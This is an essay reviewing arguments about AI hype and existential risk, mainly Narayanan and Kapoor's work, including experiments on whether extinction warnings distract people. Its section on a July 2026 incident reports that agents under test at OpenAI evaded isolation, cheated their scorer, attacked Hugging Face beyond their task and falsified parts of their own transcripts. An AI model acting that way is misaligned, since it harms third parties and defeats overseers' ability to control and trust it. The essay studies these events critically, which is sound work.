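News coverage probably matters less for beliefs about chatbots, which people can try for themselves, than for beliefs about predictive AI.

### Literacy or contestation

Narayanan and Kapoor want readers and reporters to know more about AI. In his guide for CJR, Kapoor tells reporters to ask what data a model learned from, whether anyone has tested it in realistic conditions, and which of its errors would do the most damage. If the model has not been validated in the real world, he says they should not believe the company.

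The best argument for this approach is that it has worked. Social Sentinel claimed that its software could use students' social media posts to spot those at risk of harming themselves. Reporters at the Dallas Morning News asked experts, who said that nobody could reliably detect suicidal thoughts from a single post. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before the University of Michigan tested it. The health news site Stat then ran a series of investigations, and Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version a year after the test.

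It is less clear whether a checklist can spread this skill. Kapoor and Narayanan don't report testing whether people who use theirs judge AI more accurately, and experts don't agree on what the public should learn. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as a fault to describe AI as acting without human supervision or as an inscrutable black box. Yet CNTI recommends explaining to readers that AI is relatively autonomous and hard even for experts to interpret. Companies now sell agents that do long tasks on their own, so under the checklist an accurate article about one could be faulted for saying that it acts without supervision.

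The checklist's eighteen pitfalls also cover only claims that overstate AI, so they would not help a reader spot an article that makes AI sound weaker than it is. Morris (2026) presents *VET*, a framework for sorting public claims about AI, which identifies "AI Denial" as a common narrative alongside "AI Hype", and argues that exaggerated positions in general threaten public understanding.

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, reject this approach. They think hype is a problem because it helps the AI industry gather power and money, spreads AI quickly through society and leaves the public with little say, not because it is inaccurate. Instead of literacy, they recommend contestation, by which they mean undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and building collective power to pursue other paths. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*,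 likewise warn that calling things hype or snake oil "falls woefully short".

Their case is strongest where the technology works. If the claims made for a face recognition system are true, debunking hype does nothing for the people it is used to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor's own work offers some support. Their book also covers AI that is harmful even when it works well, such as mass surveillance. And Narayanan told Hendrix that YouTube responds much better to copyright holders, who have legal backing, than to ordinary users whose videos it has wrongly removed. Those users lack leverage, and understanding the software better wouldn't give them any.

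Narayanan and Kapoor don't go as far as Chowdhary, Zhang and Green. "We're not calling for resisting AI", Narayanan said in the same interview. But they have never relied on literacy alone. Kapoor spoke approvingly of communities that had resisted harmful uses of AI, and they told Matsakis that AI companies should publish regular reports on how people use their products and the harm that results. They also put the burden of proof on sellers. In a heading in the first chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, they call predictive AI "an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence". Enforcing that standard would require outside audits and a regulator willing to act on them, and getting those would require winning a political fight.

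The disagreement is about whether customers would stop buying a system if they knew the truth about it. A hospital with a poor sepsis alarm probably would, but the police forces and armies that Ongweso had in mind in The New Republic probably would not.

But challenging an AI system also requires facts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of such challenges, reports that institutions often begin by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible, so challengers have to document both. It also warns challengers against letting the dispute become purely technical, because the institution's own justifications may then set the terms. Even after a court or regulator orders changes, institutions often delay them or make only some of them.

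## Warnings about AI risk: the argument, the experiments and the record

Narayanan and Kapoor count alarming claims about AI as hype, as well as flattering ones. The most alarming claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning it might cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

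Critics complain that warnings about AI risk overstate what AI can do, draw attention away from the harm it does now, and help AI companies by making their products seem powerful. People often make all three complaints at once, but each could be true without the others. For example, a warning could be correct and still help AI companies sell their products.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the first two complaints. He wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) in response to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus calls such scenarios fantasies and thinks the constant focus on them has made matters worse. Richard Seymour makes the complaint about companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reads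 insiders' warnings of extinction as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The science writer Philip Ball likewise calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

### Two books and an ugly word

In chapter 5 of *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that existential risk from AI is overstated. They don't rule out very advanced AI. They describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung made it easier to get a machine to do a new task, and say nobody knows how many rungs remain. But they doubt that an AI would suddenly escape human control, and worry more about what people will do with it. They would rather defend against particular dangers, such as engineered viruses, than try to prevent powerful AI from being built.

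The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go much further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" itself as a marketing term, and they group people who predict doom with people who predict paradise because both assume that the technology is enormously powerful. If AI keeps getting better, Bender and Hanna will find it harder to maintain that its power is mostly marketing, while Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that people decide how to use it.

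Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology and warns of their consequences. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, benefits if investors think its advertising is irresistible, so a critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

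Criticism is criti-hype only if the claim it rests on is exaggerated. The term fits criticism of Facebook's advertising if the advertising is less effective than Meta suggests. Applying it to extinction warnings assumes that the risk is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute.

### What a speaker's interest proves

If a roofer says your roof is about to leak and offers to replace it, it makes sense to get a second opinion, because he gains if you believe him. But his interest in the job doesn't affect whether the roof is sound.

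The same applies to AI companies. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That is a good reason to discount what they say about matters they can't know better than anyone else, such as humanity's prospects, but not to ignore what they say about events inside their companies, where they are often the only witnesses. Marcus makes roughly this distinction about Coxon, whom he considers well placed to describe what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think but out of his depth on some other points.

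A company that sells AI can gain if people believe the technology is almost godlike, but also if they believe it needs no drastic regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who think current problems deserve the attention. If a speaker's interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute Clegg's too. Not everyone who warns of extinction works for an AI company. Many academics signed the 2023 statement, and Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google that year so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company.

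Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk also increased, but they suggest that ChatGPT caused both. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the roofer's rule applies here too.) The ChatGPT explanation is simpler, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the warnings had a smaller effect on investors, which nobody seems to have measured.

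### Do warnings distract people?

The best-known version of the distraction complaint is a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint into steps. The complaint is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, and turns public discussion and legislation towards future systems, so that present harms go unaddressed. Each step and the conclusion need evidence. More investment, for instance, could also pay for work on present harms.

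In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings distract ordinary people from those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

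The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make participants consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the capability rating for those harms too, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes.

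One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered across the three experiments, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably a fluke. Even so, "do not distract" in the paper's title is a firmer claim than the one in the results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

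Experience with campaigns supports the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If extinction warnings barely hold the public's attention, they can't be diverting much of it from other issues.

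But participants can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as serious harms without choosing between them, while a minister planning a summit has to decide what goes on the agenda. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, reports that people discussed existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the UK held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

To show that this displaced work on present harms, researchers would need to find hearings, grants or bills that shrank or disappeared as a result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The overview reasonably treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. The experiments are strong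 evidence against the idea that warnings make the public forget about present harms, but they provide little evidence about whether warnings have that effect on governments.

### Radiologists and mathematicians

Nobody can test a warning of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. Most such warnings also describe extinction as a possibility rather than a certainty. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like human extinction. If that estimate were right, humanity would probably survive, but the warning would still have been worth giving. People can, however, check whether AI is becoming extremely capable, which is one premise of the warnings.

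The sceptics' favourite example is Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The clarification is reasonable, but it came nine years after the advice, too late to help any medical student who had followed it.

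The mathematics results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Ball's view that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, AI made news by matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the last few months of 2026, AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

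OpenAI had released the largest batch on 6 October, with results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction".

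Even here, readers of company announcements needed to check how many problems the company had tried. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 and got results on roughly 9% of them, compared with the 45% in an earlier announcement. It published its prompts for only ten. Still, an AI that solves 9% of a long list of major open problems is astonishing.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results in mathematics, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could find some. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, but a program that reads scans still needs a hospital to buy it, doctors to trust it, and somebody to take responsibility when it misses a tumour.

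This difference explains much of the forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar observation about Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote an essay in 2021 on what 2026 would look like and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change. People who warn about AI have often been too quick to predict how it would change society, while sceptics have often underestimated what it would be able to do.

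The complaint that warnings overstate AI's abilities is therefore much weaker than it was when *AI Snake Oil* came out. But proving theorems is harmless, so the mathematics results don't show whether capable AI would do anything dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, which they used mostly to work out how to cheat the program that scored them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

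These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. If METR's interests distorted the report, they probably made it milder.

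The report counts against the view that talk of dangerous AI is promotion, because outsiders described harmful behaviour that OpenAI had failed to prevent, and few customers want software that attacks other companies. The press didn't treat it as an advertisement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised readers of Fortune an account of what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Seymour could reply that even a disaster advertises a product's power, but if warnings, silence and accidents all count as advertising, no evidence could count against the theory.

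People can still exaggerate a real event. Within days of METR's report, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a very popular summary that described "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patel's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to Patel's language. The word "civilizations" suggests a people with a history, but METR had described programs trying to cheat on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about anthropomorphism, but here the exaggeration started with a podcaster rather than the company.

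Calls by company leaders to slow down are harder to judge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier" because safety work is not keeping up with what AI can do. A cynic would say that this advertises the strength of Anthropic's models, and that rules for everyone would hurt smaller rivals more than a company that can afford lawyers and testers. Another reading is that Amodei is inviting regulators into his own business and risking revenue by telling customers that the product is hard to control. Both could be true. Actions are better evidence of motive than speeches, because a company that holds back its own models loses revenue immediately, while one that only asks for general rules may never lose any.

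### "Normal technology" after the summer of 2026

Collins calls the book's critique of business practice excellent but thinks its arguments against existential risk are less developed and "not as strong". He adds that Narayanan and Kapoor have developed them a lot since.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their argument about AI risk mainly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from people's decisions to use them, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and argue that drastic measures against it would do great damage if AI turned out to be normal. They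 prefer resilience, preparing society to absorb and respond to shocks it can't predict.

The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Watters (2026) objects to it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* and stresses that, at least as rhetoric, it is very different from "snake oil". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

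The guide also contains their best answer to Collins. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Even a brilliant program can't run a power station unless somebody connects it. The mathematics results don't refute this argument, because it doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. But it depends on people keeping control of those connections.

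Kapoor and Narayanan had written in the guide, "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." But in July, agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them for customers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That confidence was odd, since their own book is about companies that mislead their customers.

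Narayanan and Kapoor keep the framework. They side with security specialists who blame OpenAI's poor precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money would do more good spent on control, which limits what agents can do whatever their aims, than on alignment, which tries to give them the right aims. Marcus and Ball might be surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor also credit the AI safety community, where many of the extinction warnings come from, with keeping up pressure on companies over these incidents.

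Kapoor and Narayanan also believe that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, so society had time to react. METR's findings partly support this. The agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, but only on a small scale.

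Investigators can only study the incidents they find, which weakens this argument. Agents that hid their actions well would not appear in the record, so a record full of clumsy agents is weak evidence that all agents are clumsy. It is better evidence about the agents of 2026, when METR could read more than a thousand transcripts, than about later agents, which may be more skilful.

Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies invest in it and policymakers step in. Their own account of how companies behave suggests that companies are unlikely to make that investment unless policymakers step in.
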